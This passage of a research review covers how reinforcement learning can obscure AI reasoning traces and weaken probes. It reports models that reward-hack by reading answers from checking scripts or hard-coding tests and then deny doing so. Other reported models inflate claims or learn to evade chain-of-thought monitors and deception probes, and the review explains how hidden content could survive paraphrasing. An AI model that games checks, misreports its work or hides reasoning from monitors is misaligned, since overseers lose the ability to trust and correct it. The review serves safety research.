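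A · ∇ log π(z | x) + A · ∇ log π(y | x, z)

The first changes how likely the model is to write the trace z, and the second changes how likely it is to give the answer y after that trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a study from late 2025, finds a cause of spillover in each.

The second part changes the parameters so that answers look more acceptable, and this may make traces look more acceptable too. The study calls this parametric spillover. Nothing in the network's structure prevents it, because a model has to learn where reasoning ends and the answer begins. The software developer Armin Ronacher describes where reasoning tokens go as a learned convention. He has seen older models, with reasoning mode switched off, write their thoughts into computer commands that discard the text.

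The first part of the update causes conditional spillover, which depends on the trace influencing the answer. Suppose every attempt cheats and earns a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if the answer mentions the cheating. Suppose also that the answer mentions it 60% of the time when the trace does, and 10% of the time when the trace doesn't. Attempts whose traces mention the cheating then earn 0.70 on average, and the rest earn 0.95. If both kinds are equally common, traces that mention the cheating have an average advantage of −0.125 and the rest have an average advantage of 0.125, even though the grader never sees the traces.

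This pressure lasts only while the trace affects whether the answer is penalised. Once the model keeps the remark out of its answers whatever its trace contains, traces that mention the cheating get the same reward of 1 as traces that don't. The damage therefore depends partly on whether the model learns to edit its answers before it learns to stop mentioning the cheating in its traces.

### The spillover experiments

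lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, first demonstrated the effect in July 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles and penalised features of its answers but never of its traces. In one puzzle, the model learns which objects set off a detector and works out whether a new object would. It lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer, and in some runs the word disappeared from the traces as well.

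The other puzzle was Largest Island, where the model must find the size of the largest connected region in a grid and submit it to a checking script. The researchers added a random number to the target, so the model could pass only by altering the script or reading the answer from it. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable holding the answer, the phrase almost vanished from the traces, but the model kept reading the variable. It usually wrote "answer" instead, which a human reader would understand, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

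A second version of the penalty was harder to avoid by using a synonym. GPT-4.1 mini judged the short explanation that accompanied each command, and the model lost reward if the explanation mentioned reading the script. The judge saw neither the command nor the trace. Over 10,000 episodes, such mentions became rarer in the traces too. The model passed 82.6% of the time, 11 percentage points less than without the penalty. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the judge's score for the traces fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so longer training may strengthen the effect and reduce the loss in pass rate. The answers also became less honest. In most attempts, the model read the script and claimed in the same turn that it could not.

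Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the hack probably needed little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn tricks specific to it. The researchers said they got the effect without trying hard. The two banned phrases were the first they tried, though they needed a few attempts to set up the judge.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, by the same group, averaged ten runs per condition in three environments. In a new version of the terminal task, Qwen3-8B nearly always submitted the right answer but less often mentioned in its traces that it had read the answer from the script. In the second environment, the researchers chose the correct answers at random and revealed them in hints, such as a remark that a professor had named the answer. Qwen3-4B lost reward for mentioning the hint in its answer. It then mentioned the hint much less in its trace too,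 although it had no other way of knowing the correct answer.

In the third environment, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the fully expanded derivative in its answer. The expanded form disappeared from its reasoning traces as well. A reader objected that the model had concealed nothing, because the monitor looked only for that expression and the model had stopped writing it. The researchers agreed. They interpret the result as a large change in how the model reasons, and accept that the word "obfuscate" in their title can cause confusion.

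The researchers nonetheless conclude that training only on outputs is "not a viable strategy" for avoiding obfuscation. Three small environments can't support such a general claim, especially since each one penalises answers for containing something the trace would naturally mention. The results do show that following the rule does not guarantee an informative trace. The researchers also note that their models left out only reasoning they did not need to write down, or wrote that they had used one method when they had used another. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models struggle to hide reasoning they need.

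### Reasoning that does no work

Answer-only training can also leave reasoning in the trace after it has stopped contributing to the answer. One participant in the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an essay about strange language in traces, calls this vestigial reasoning. Because the update reinforces everything in a successful attempt, the model can learn to produce a line of argument that merely happened to accompany good answers early in training, and keep producing it.

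In one experiment, researchers trained a model to decide loan applications and rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and denying Americans. After training, they made it answer immediately, without writing a reasoning trace. Most of its decisions stayed the same, so the reasoning it normally wrote had little effect on them. The network had learned a shorter path to the answer, but the old reasoning did not lower the reward, so nothing in training pushed the model to stop writing it.

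The same process can make a trace misleading without any penalty on what the trace says. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A trace that discusses income will usually conclude that a high income is good, and so lead to the wrong decision. Traces that ignore income or give other reasons for the decision more often lead to the right decision. RL reinforces those traces, so the model ends up following a rule about income while giving other reasons.

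This makes spillover harder to diagnose, since an innocent trace may be a leftover rather than an attempt to hide something. In another small experiment, a model filed expense claims. It earned more reward for larger claims and lost reward if a monitor found an open plan to lie in its trace. The model learned to inflate the figures while its traces stayed innocent, and it kept inflating them when the experimenter deleted the traces. The experimenter could not find a version of the task in which the model needed to plan the lie and still escaped the monitor.

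A length penalty would probably remove much of the useless text, but it would put direct training pressure on the trace and could encourage the model to pack more meaning into fewer words. Kokotajlo would rather let models ramble, because a model that has to choose its words carefully may also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. The counterargument is that a longer trace gives a model more room to hide a message.

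### Habits inherited from earlier models

Anthropic fine-tunes new models on transcripts from earlier ones, which can pass on habits the earlier models acquired under training pressure. Redwood Research says OpenAI sometimes does this too.

Odd vocabulary may be a visible example. The traces of OpenAI's o3 were full of words such as "marinade" and "illusions" that made no sense in context. Participants in the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* point out that the same words appear in traces from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One suspects that OpenAI trained the newer models partly on o3's traces. Another notes that all three models may have started from the same base model, which would explain the shared words equally well.

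To stop such words from spreading, a developer can discard the transcripts that contain them. It can't search for omissions the same way, because a trace that leaves out a motive may look like one from a model that never had the motive. Some unwanted content also seems to survive filtering. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which goals passed from one model to another through reasoning traces even though researchers had filtered against some of those goals. It also gives the natural objection that developers choose most transcripts because they lead to success, so those transcripts should carry few values from one model to the next.

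One reader of Redwood's review of OpenAI's accident suggested that training a new model to imitate an earlier model's traces could do harm even when those traces were honest, because it could teach the new model that a trace should look nice. The reader was unsure how much this matters. Without those traces to imitate, a model might begin RL writing its own in the style of ordinary chat answers, which may be no more faithful.

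In an appendix to Redwood's critique of Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt discusses why Claude's traces seem less revealing than those of OpenAI's models. He guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against their traces, quite apart from the grading accidents. On his account, Claude models do not distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so rewarding answers would easily affect the traces too. He also finds it plausible that the transcripts Anthropic uses to start a new model off include cases in which an older model clearly reasoned about something without writing it in the trace, a habit the new model could inherit.

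Evidence on controllability gives this account mixed support. Claude models have tended to follow instructions about their traces more often than other companies' models, as expected if they treat a trace much like an answer. But newer Claude models follow such instructions less often than older ones. That could be because longer RL on tasks with checkable answers makes traces less like answers, or because Anthropic no longer puts the same direct pressure on traces. If the first explanation is right, spillover might weaken as developers do more RL of this kind.

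The tidy English of Claude's reasoning traces is even harder to explain. A participant in the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* guesses that spillover has affected every Anthropic model, and argues that polished traces should make people suspect optimisation pressure. Another replies that traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models are readable too, and that o3 is the exception. He objects that no observation could count against the theory if readable traces are evidence of pressure and unreadable ones are evidence of what happens without it. OpenAI also fine-tuned o3's traces during its safety training, and they became harder to read. Outsiders seldom know what pressure a company applied, so they cannot tell from style alone whether it made the traces readable.

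Greenblatt thinks such pressure mostly affects what a model writes when it doesn't need to write anything. He does not expect it to make a model much better at long reasoning that doesn't show in the trace. If he is right, spillover and inheritance are more likely to remove incidental remarks that reveal a model's motives than to keep a monitor from catching a complicated plan.

### Repairing tasks and choosing models

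A developer that never trains on a monitor's verdicts will still act on them, by fixing flawed tasks and preferring versions of the model that the monitor flags less often. Over many rounds, this can favour hacking that the monitor misses, as Redwood also warns.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model exploits flaws in 100 training tasks. Its reasoning trace shows the exploit in 80 of the tasks and gives no sign of it in the other 20. In each round of training, the monitor catches 90% of the openly exploited flaws and 10% of the others, and the developer fixes those it catches.

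| Round | Flaws exploited openly | Flaws exploited silently | Flaws found and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 74 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| After round 3 | 0.1 | 14.6 | – |

About 15 flaws remain, although the monitor's count has fallen from 74 to about 2. The model exploits nearly all of them without mentioning it, and later training continues to reward those hacks. The repairs have still removed 85% of the flaws. Unlike a penalty on traces, they remove the reward for hacking the repaired tasks, whether or not the model mentions the hack. But the developer needs some other way to find flaws, such as having people examine a random sample of tasks, so that it does not mistake the monitor's count for the real one.

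Choosing between finished models exerts less pressure than a penalty can. Picking one model out of 16 provides at most 4 bits (log₂ 16) of information about how the monitor scores models, while a penalty during RL can provide feedback on each of millions of attempts. The risk from selection grows when developers repeat it across many versions and then train new models on transcripts from the ones they chose.

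### Separate models, paraphrasing and targeted rewards

Kokotajlo has proposed dividing the work between two models, one that writes the trace and one that reads it and writes the answer. Researchers now call this arrangement "mind and face", though he originally called the mind the "shoggoth", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Penalizing the face for what it reveals therefore doesn't change the mind's parameters, which prevents parametric spillover.

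Separating the "mind", which writes the reasoning traces, from the "face", which writes the answers, does not prevent conditional spillover if the mind still receives the full reward, because the mind gets more reward when its traces lead the face to write acceptable answers. In the July experiment, a simplified version of this separation sometimes kept the word "detector" in the traces, but results varied widely between runs.

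The later study therefore added reward targeting, which leaves the penalty out of the part of the update that concerns the trace:

A_task · ∇ log π(z | x) + A · ∇ log π(y | x, z)

Here A_task is the advantage calculated from the task score alone. In the earlier example, every attempt scored 1 on the task, so A_task is zero for both kinds of trace, and neither becomes more likely relative to the other. Reward targeting alone would still leave parametric spillover, since a single model would learn from the penalty on its answers.

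With both remedies, the terminal task showed no spillover and the reward stayed high. In the polynomial task, the expanded derivative mostly returned to the traces and the reward was unchanged. In the hint task, each remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint in the trace but lowered the training reward, and the two together brought it close to zero. The training reward combines the task score with the penalty, so a low reward could mean wrong answers, answers that mentioned the hint, or both. Any of these would make a developer hesitate to adopt the method.

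Long expected two models to be harder to train than one, because a developer cannot easily tell which model to credit for a good answer. They would also be less efficient to run, because the system has to switch models whenever reasoning starts or stops. Reward targeting avoids the second model but requires the developer to separate the task score from the penalty. This is simple when a program checks the result and a judge checks the wording, but it may be impossible when a single rating covers how useful, polite and safe an answer is. A reader of the July note suggested a simpler measure, giving traces and answers separate vocabularies. The researchers have not reported testing it.

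Another proposal is to have a separate model paraphrase the trace before the face reads it, to destroy any private code in the wording. This would give only partial protection. If 3 bits of hidden information survived in each kilobyte, a trace of 100 kilobytes could carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters of plain text, which is enough for a short instruction but far too little for a long argument. A better code might carry more. The paraphraser also adds computation and may blur details that the answer depends on. Paraphrasing cannot restore what the mind left out, and the spillover experiments mostly produced omissions and false accounts rather than codes.

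### The smaller cause

The share of trajectories affected lends some support to Redwood's view that spillover and inheritance may matter more than the grading accidents did. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, whereas rewards for answers apply to nearly all of them. Redwood assumes that the effects of pressure add up. If so, spillover would match the accident with an average effect per trajectory only 1.5% as strong as the pressure from that grader.

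Nobody has measured that average effect in a frontier model. The spillover experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and penalties chosen to conflict with an honest trace, whereas most rewards for answers involve no such conflict. Guan, Wang and colleagues tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found no material decline on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the traces became shorter and monitorability fell. The small models dropped their revealing remarks on the same kind of task.

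Keeping traces away from graders is also the easier safeguard to check. Redwood's substitution test can detect a grader that reacts to traces, but it would miss even severe spillover, because spillover can occur when the reward does not depend on the trace. Detecting spillover requires comparing runs with and without the penalty on answers, which is expensive at frontier scale.

Redwood also compares spillover with a small accident rather than with the practice Mowshowitz wants to forbid. A developer that deliberately penalised traces could do so in every episode, using a monitor built to find incriminating remarks. The accidents are little evidence of how much damage that would do, and it could easily do more than spillover does.

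## Rewards taken from a model's internal activations

The ban in *The Most Forbidden Technique* also covers probes, which read a concept such as deception from a model's internal activations. In its simplest form, a probe computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations in one layer, researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. A developer can add this number to the reward like any other score. Critics who call the rule too blunt mostly have this practice in mind. Nobody reads raw activations the way people read traces, and a developer can train as many different probes as it has labelled data for.

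### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

The method at the centre of the dispute comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method because it offers Silico, a platform for training language models, and published a reproduction of the method when it announced Silico's private beta.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning from feature rewards, a method meant to make a chat model invent fewer facts. Checking a long answer properly takes a lot of compute because a capable model has to search the web for each claim. But the chat model's activations often indicate that a claim is doubtful even when asking the model wouldn't reveal it, and a probe can read them with little compute.

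They had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, answer questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or hallucinated. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair its hallucinations. The researchers then trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations to imitate these judgements:

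- The first finds the claims in a text.
- The second estimates how likely a claim is to be a hallucination.
- The third estimates whether a retraction deals with the hallucination.
- The fourth estimates whether a correction does.

During RL, whenever the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response. The reward for a retraction or correction was

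R = legibility × relevance × probe(h₀)

where h₀ stands for the activations that a frozen copy of the original Gemma produces when it reads the response. The original Gemma also judged legibility and relevance. Because the three scores multiply, a response that pleases the probe but makes no sense earns little.

*Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two people from Goodfire, describes the frozen copy as the key trick. The hope was that it would be easier for the model to learn to stop hallucinating than to learn to evade the probe. Co-founder Tom McGrath, one of the two, also thinks that training will get around any obstacle between a model and its reward, so a good method has to make the desired behaviour the easiest thing to learn.

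### What the 58% includes

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from training, which made the model hallucinate less on its own. Another 13 came from repairing flagged claims, with the system picking the best of 32 attempts at each repair. The remaining 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which led the model to hallucinate less in the rest of the answer.

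The total reduction was 31% when the researchers left the repairs out of the answer. The original Gemma, with no RL, achieved about the same reduction when the same probes monitored it and its own repairs were included in the answer. Roughly half the headline improvement was therefore available without training on activations. Running the trained model without the probes would give only the 10% reduction.

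Prasad and colleagues also checked for some obvious forms of reward hacking. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

The reward probes also still worked after training. The system repaired hallucinations about equally well whether these probes read the trained model's activations or the original's, although the researchers tested this with only one random seed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper on the company's website, stresses that the probe remains usable as a monitor. However, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of those.

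Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of false claim, the probes will have learned to miss it too, and the final grading would not reveal it. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which reduces this concern. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes if training ran longer than their 360 steps.

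The method is much cheaper than the alternative, which gives developers a reason to adopt it regardless of the rule. The researchers spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

### The missing gradient

Many people fear that a model rewarded using a probe on its activations will learn to think the same thing in a form the probe can't read. How the training algorithm uses the probe determines whether it pushes the model to do this.

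Write τ for everything the model writes in an attempt, θ for its parameters and π for the probability that it writes τ. If the reward includes a probe reading of the model's own activations, it depends on θ as well as on τ. The gradient of the average reward J then has two terms:

∇J = E[R(τ, θ) · ∇ log π(τ)] + E[∇R(τ, θ)]

Here E is the average over attempts. The first term makes texts with high rewards more likely. The second changes the activations for a given text so that the probe scores them better, and calculating it requires tracing each parameter's effect through the probe.

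Standard policy-gradient algorithms, which developers use for nearly all RL on language models, calculate only the first term, treating the reward as a plain number attached to the attempt. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR prove that no gradient passes through the probe in this kind of training. At any one step, the text and the parameters together determine the activations, so the algorithm cannot compare two versions of the same text with different activations and reinforce the one the probe missed.

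Goodfire's frozen copy removes the second term because h₀ does not depend on the parameters being trained. A given response always earns the same reward, whatever happens inside the trained model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the human brain has a similar safeguard. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains his view that the brain's rewards depend on what a person believes but change only what the person wants, while sensory evidence updates the beliefs. Building this into a single network would require separating the parameters for beliefs from those for desires, which looks very hard. The frozen copy protects the activations used to compute the reward, but these are the activations of the copy, not of the model that is deployed.

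Omitting the second term still leaves pressure to evade the probe. Suppose two hacks both pass their tests and earn 1, and the developer subtracts the probe's score. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, and the advantages are −0.35 and 0.35. The update makes the second hack more likely, along with whatever in its wording lowered the probe's score. OpenAI's CoT monitor also contributed only a number to the reward, and the agent still learned to evade it. The model's activations can also change as a side effect of learning to write differently. If such a change happens to lower the probe's score for some kind of hack, those hacks earn more from then on.

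A participant in the discussion of Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) suspects this indirect route is more harmful, because sending a gradient through a probe would probably break only that probe, whereas RL might lead the model to behaviour that many probes miss. Nanda is less worried about RL, since training against reward models does not seem to have ruined interpretability. A reward model, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score answers, is in effect a probe on the last layer of a language model. The comparison fits Goodfire's design better than it fits a probe on the model being trained, because a reward model is normally a separate network whose parameters stay fixed.

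### Stronger penalties in a coding environment

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models to write Python functions while showing them the test that would score their work. A model could write a real solution or hard-code the result that the test expected. The researchers penalized the models using a probe trained to detect deception in other kinds of text, and they varied the size of the penalty.

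Some models became honest, but others learned to obfuscate. The researchers distinguish obfuscated activations, in which the model's internal representations change so that the probe stops responding, from obfuscated policies, in which the model writes text that the probe scores as honest. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model doesn't protect against obfuscated policies, because their text gets a low deception score even when the original model processes it. Goodfire relies on simple probes and on the legibility and relevance scores to prevent this. By the end of training in the coding environment, obfuscated policies often had lower deception scores than honest ones, so a developer choosing between models by probe score would often have picked an obfuscated policy.

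Raising either the probe penalty or the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, made honest outcomes much more likely. When both were high enough, honest models passed all the tests as often as models that had no incentive to hack, so the penalties did not reduce performance in this environment. The result held for all four models.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* explains why the KL penalty helps. The starting model rarely hard-codes answers, and it also rarely writes the convoluted text that gets a hack past the probe. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy weights each text by

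π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing it. The table uses invented figures and assumes that a disguised hack earns 0.5 more on average than an honest attempt.

| Honest attempts per disguised hack in the starting model | β | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | Disguised hacks are 22 times as common |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | Honest attempts are 7 times as common |
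| 10 | 0.1 | Disguised hacks are 15 times as common |

Doubling β reverses the outcome in the first two rows. The last row has the same penalty, but the starting model is less likely to work honestly, and the penalty is too weak to keep it honest. A higher β would fix this, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn the task. The results from the coding environment may therefore not carry over to tasks where the model rarely finds an honest solution.

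The share of lies the probe catches also matters. FAR's *Avoiding AI Deception*, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, used chat data in which human labellers preferred a deceptive answer unless a lie detector exposed it. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by RL learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies or the KL penalty was high.

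In *Steering RL Training*, ariaw and colleagues gave a model coding problems and access to the function that evaluated its answers. A penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated hacking. It worked better than a penalty from a more accurate monitor, which the researchers made by corrupting correct verdicts until 90% were right. This may be because the probe responded to early signs of a hack. In other experiments, models were able to learn to evade probes, especially when no honest response earned a high reward.

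### Drift without a probe in the reward

Another result from the same coding environment is awkward for both sides. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models without a probe in the reward, using a length penalty that made hard-coding the best strategy. They then took general deception probes that had been trained on other material and tested them on the hard-coded answers.

A probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The general probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 during training, which at the lower end is worse than guessing.

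This is representation drift, a change in how a model encodes a concept. The researchers think the models came to represent hard-coding as honest. Consistent with this, the share of the models' responses that called hard-coding acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. The drift was no larger with a probe penalty than in ordinary training.

Probes may therefore stop working even when they are left out of the reward, just as traces may become uninformative even when graders never see them. Defenders of probe rewards can argue that this weakens the charge that such rewards destroy a tool that would otherwise have survived. But a developer who holds back a general deception probe as an independent check may also find that it has stopped working for reasons unrelated to probe rewards.

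The network still contained the information after training. A fresh probe, trained on examples of hard-coding from the same environment, reached an AUC of 1.00. Such a probe would help a developer who knows what to look for, but it requires labelled examples. The researchers could produce these because they knew which answers were hard-coded. A developer worried about a kind of deception it has not yet identified would have no such examples and would have to depend on general probes like the ones that failed.

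### Holding some measures out of training

Kokotajlo has proposed a version of the rule that does not depend on whether a measure uses outputs, traces or activations. He points out that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for what developers care about, which is good behaviour when the stakes are high. He sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but never on traces. He considers it essential that developers keep at least one test of what the model is really thinking, and preferably several, and that they never train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it".

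*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* calls Kokotajlo's rule the best statement of when the technique should be forbidden, and uses the probe experiments to support it. The rule allows any measure in the reward as long as sufficiently independent ones are kept out, so that the developer can still check the result. Mowshowitz's rule instead restricts which measures can go into the reward.

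For reasoning traces, the two may lead to the same practice. Kokotajlo thinks traces are the best candidate for the held-out test, though he is open to other suggestions. A developer who followed his advice could reward a model for its probe scores but would not train on its traces.

An older proposal, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, suggests holding out a version of the model from training, rather than holding out a measure. A company could train on interpretability techniques if it ran its safety evaluations on the version from before that training and made that version as widely available as the new one. Nobody should then trust the new version more than the old one. Outsiders could study the earlier version, but it can't reveal problems that the later training introduced.

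Another suggestion from the debate is that developers train on almost none of their measures, use some to choose between training methods, and reserve the best for warning that alignment is failing.

### How to tell whether a measure is independent

Kokotajlo's version depends on the word "similar", and similarity between measures is hard to assess. How well one probe checks another can vary greatly, even when both have the same accuracy. In the invented example below, each probe misses 10 of 100 deceptive responses.

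| Of 100 deceptive responses | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training probe misses | 10 | 10 |
| Held-out probe misses | 10 | 10 |
| Both miss | 1 | 8 |
| Held-out probe catches, of those the training probe misses | 90% | 20% |

Suppose training removes every kind of deception that the training probe catches and leaves the rest. The held-out probe still catches 90% of what remains if its errors are unrelated to the training probe's, but only 20% if their errors overlap, even though its accuracy before training is the same in both cases. Goodfire's experiment may have this overlap, since both the reward and the final evaluation depend on Gemini's judgements.

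A developer can estimate the overlap before training by running both probes on labelled examples, but training may lead the model to kinds of deception that those examples don't include. Optimising one measure can also make another less reliable along with it, even if the two had different blind spots at the start. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* treats this as a separate form of correlation. Its author's research group, Aether, is studying how different monitors are correlated.

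The most direct test is to train against one measure in an environment where the researchers know the truth, and track the other measures throughout. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, for example, probes still detected most hacks after the model had learned to evade a CoT monitor. Taufeeque and colleagues' fresh probe does not settle the separate question of whether one probe still works after training against another, because that model had trained with no probe in the reward. Applying any such result to a frontier model also requires assuming that the measures are related in the same way there, which a developer can't verify for misbehaviour it has no other way of detecting.

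Probes do have an advantage over CoT monitors here, because a developer can train new ones on different data, at different layers or after RL has finished. If one type fails, others may still work. Nanda mentions non-linear probes and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. CoT monitors all read the same text, so a better monitor can't recover something the model has stopped writing down, but a probe might still find it in the activations. When a developer trains against a probe, human readers also still have the traces as a separate source of evidence, provided the traces remain informative.

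That last condition matters because a reward based on probes still changes what the model writes. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that the obfuscated policies seen so far are fairly easy to spot in the trace. The case for probe rewards therefore depends partly on readable traces, and a developer that had already damaged its traces would have less reason to think such rewards safe.

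How a developer maintains its probes may also affect their independence. Nanda is more concerned about retraining the reward probe regularly, say every 100 steps, than about leaving it frozen. A model can evade a frozen probe by changing how it represents the concept, and a new probe would probably find the new representation. Repeated retraining keeps catching these changes, so training eventually pushes the model toward representations that no probe can read. A commenter objected that a model that has evaded probes by moving to another readable representation may keep doing that. Nanda also expected retraining to make the method more effective, which would tempt developers to use it. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining made little difference to how often their models ended up honest.

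### Replies from defenders of the strict rule

Schoen argues that each measure developers train on leaves them fewer to check, and this applies most strongly to activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may well now hide it, and the developer has no deeper measure left to check. Nanda replies that activations can be probed in many ways, and that training may ruin some probes without ruining all of them. On the present evidence he seems right about the variety of probes, but Schoen is right that nobody has shown which of them would still work after such training in a frontier model.

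Others doubt that developers know enough to choose a valid holdout. The available measures may be so closely correlated that none is an independent check on the others, and a company might discover this only after training on most of them. On this view, training on the last independent measure would be an emergency step that the company should disclose publicly.

The conditional proposal about publishing older models also includes an argument for caution, based on a comparison between training on interpretability and natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect, further capability training produces new ones, and after many rounds the surviving behaviours are those the tools can't detect. The experiments barely address this argument because neither went through many such rounds. Taufeeque and colleagues trained in one environment with one known hack, and Goodfire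 trained for 360 steps on one fault.

Goodfire's longer-term plans attract stronger criticism than its hallucination work. In an essay on what it calls intentional design, Goodfire describes breaking a model into parts with known meanings, using them to predict what the model would learn from each piece of training data, and then changing what it learns. Critics reply that this is safe only if the company can identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts it doesn't understand.

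Some of the dispute is about who would use the technique. One critic mainly objected to Goodfire helping frontier developers train on activations for money. Nanda, who had spoken to people at the company, was fairly sure that this was not its main plan. He also thought that frontier developers would find such methods painful to add to their training systems and would do so only for a large gain. Other participants disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take him a few days at most. Nanda conceded that adding a probe would be "only fairly annoying".

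Schoen expects developers to adopt a probe reward that seems to fix reward hacking even if no one has a held-out detector they trust. Nanda replies that probes are not yet proven as a test, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Developers therefore have less to lose today by training on probes, but they also can't rely as much on a held-out probe to show that the training worked.

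## Training that rewards informative reasoning

Mowshowitz's wording forbids any reward that depends on a trace's content, even one meant to make the trace more revealing. OpenAI's advice was less final, since in 2025 it still hoped researchers would find safe ways to optimise traces. Researchers have since tried rewarding traces for being informative, teaching models to admit when they exploit a flaw, and rewarding models for honesty in a report separate from the trace.

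### Mutual information as a reward

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward a model for writing traces that make its answer predictable. They try to raise the conditional mutual information between trace and answer, which is how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer when the reader already knows the prompt:

I(Y; Z | X) = E[log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x)]

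π(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x after writing trace z. π(y | x) is the average of that probability over all the traces the model might have written for the prompt. E is the average over attempts. If the model would answer the same way whatever it wrote in the trace, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Nobody can average over every possible trace, but RL already produces several attempts at each prompt. The researchers take the answer from attempt i and calculate how likely the model would have been to give it after each of the n traces in the group. The reward is

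rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · [log π(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(yᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |yᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of seven others. The average is 0.1875, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.1875), or about 1.45. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all eight traces, the reward is zero, however thorough the reasoning looks.

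This calculation uses only the model's own probabilities. It needs no labels marking answers as honest or hacked and no judgments from a monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses. The researchers also cap rewards at each group's 75th percentile, which concentrates training on the least informative traces.

Mutual information measures how closely a trace and its answer are linked, but not whether the trace means what it appears to mean. Suppose half of a model's traces describe a hack and half describe honest work. If the code always matches the description, the trace carries one bit of information about whether the code is a hack. It also carries one bit if the code always does the opposite. To discourage private encodings like this, the researchers add a penalty that grows when the answers following a given trace become too different from those the starting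 model would have given. A budget, ε, sets how much change they allow.

The mutual-information reward changes only how the model writes its trace, and the penalty changes only how it writes its answer. Because the reward puts direct pressure on the trace, Mowshowitz's rule forbids it.

### Repairing degraded traces

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces they had deliberately made less useful. They first shortened the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, by penalising length on difficult science questions. After 200 training steps, its median trace on the GPQA-Diamond science benchmark fell from 881 tokens to 261, and its combined score for coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

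With ε at 1, training on mutual information recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and 24% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for these results.

Longer traces also explain much of the recovery. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically more monitorable, and this training made the compressed traces longer again. The researchers also saved a model after only 100 steps of compression, whose traces were about as long as those of the repaired model:

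| Questions | 200 steps of compression, then repair | 100 steps of compression, no repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.66 with 384 tokens | 3.62 with 367 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.91 with 119 tokens | 3.91 with 115 tokens |
| AIME | 3.69 with 1,637 tokens | 3.73 with 1,583 tokens |

At similar lengths, the repaired model has no consistent advantage. A developer could have had about the same result by compressing the traces less.

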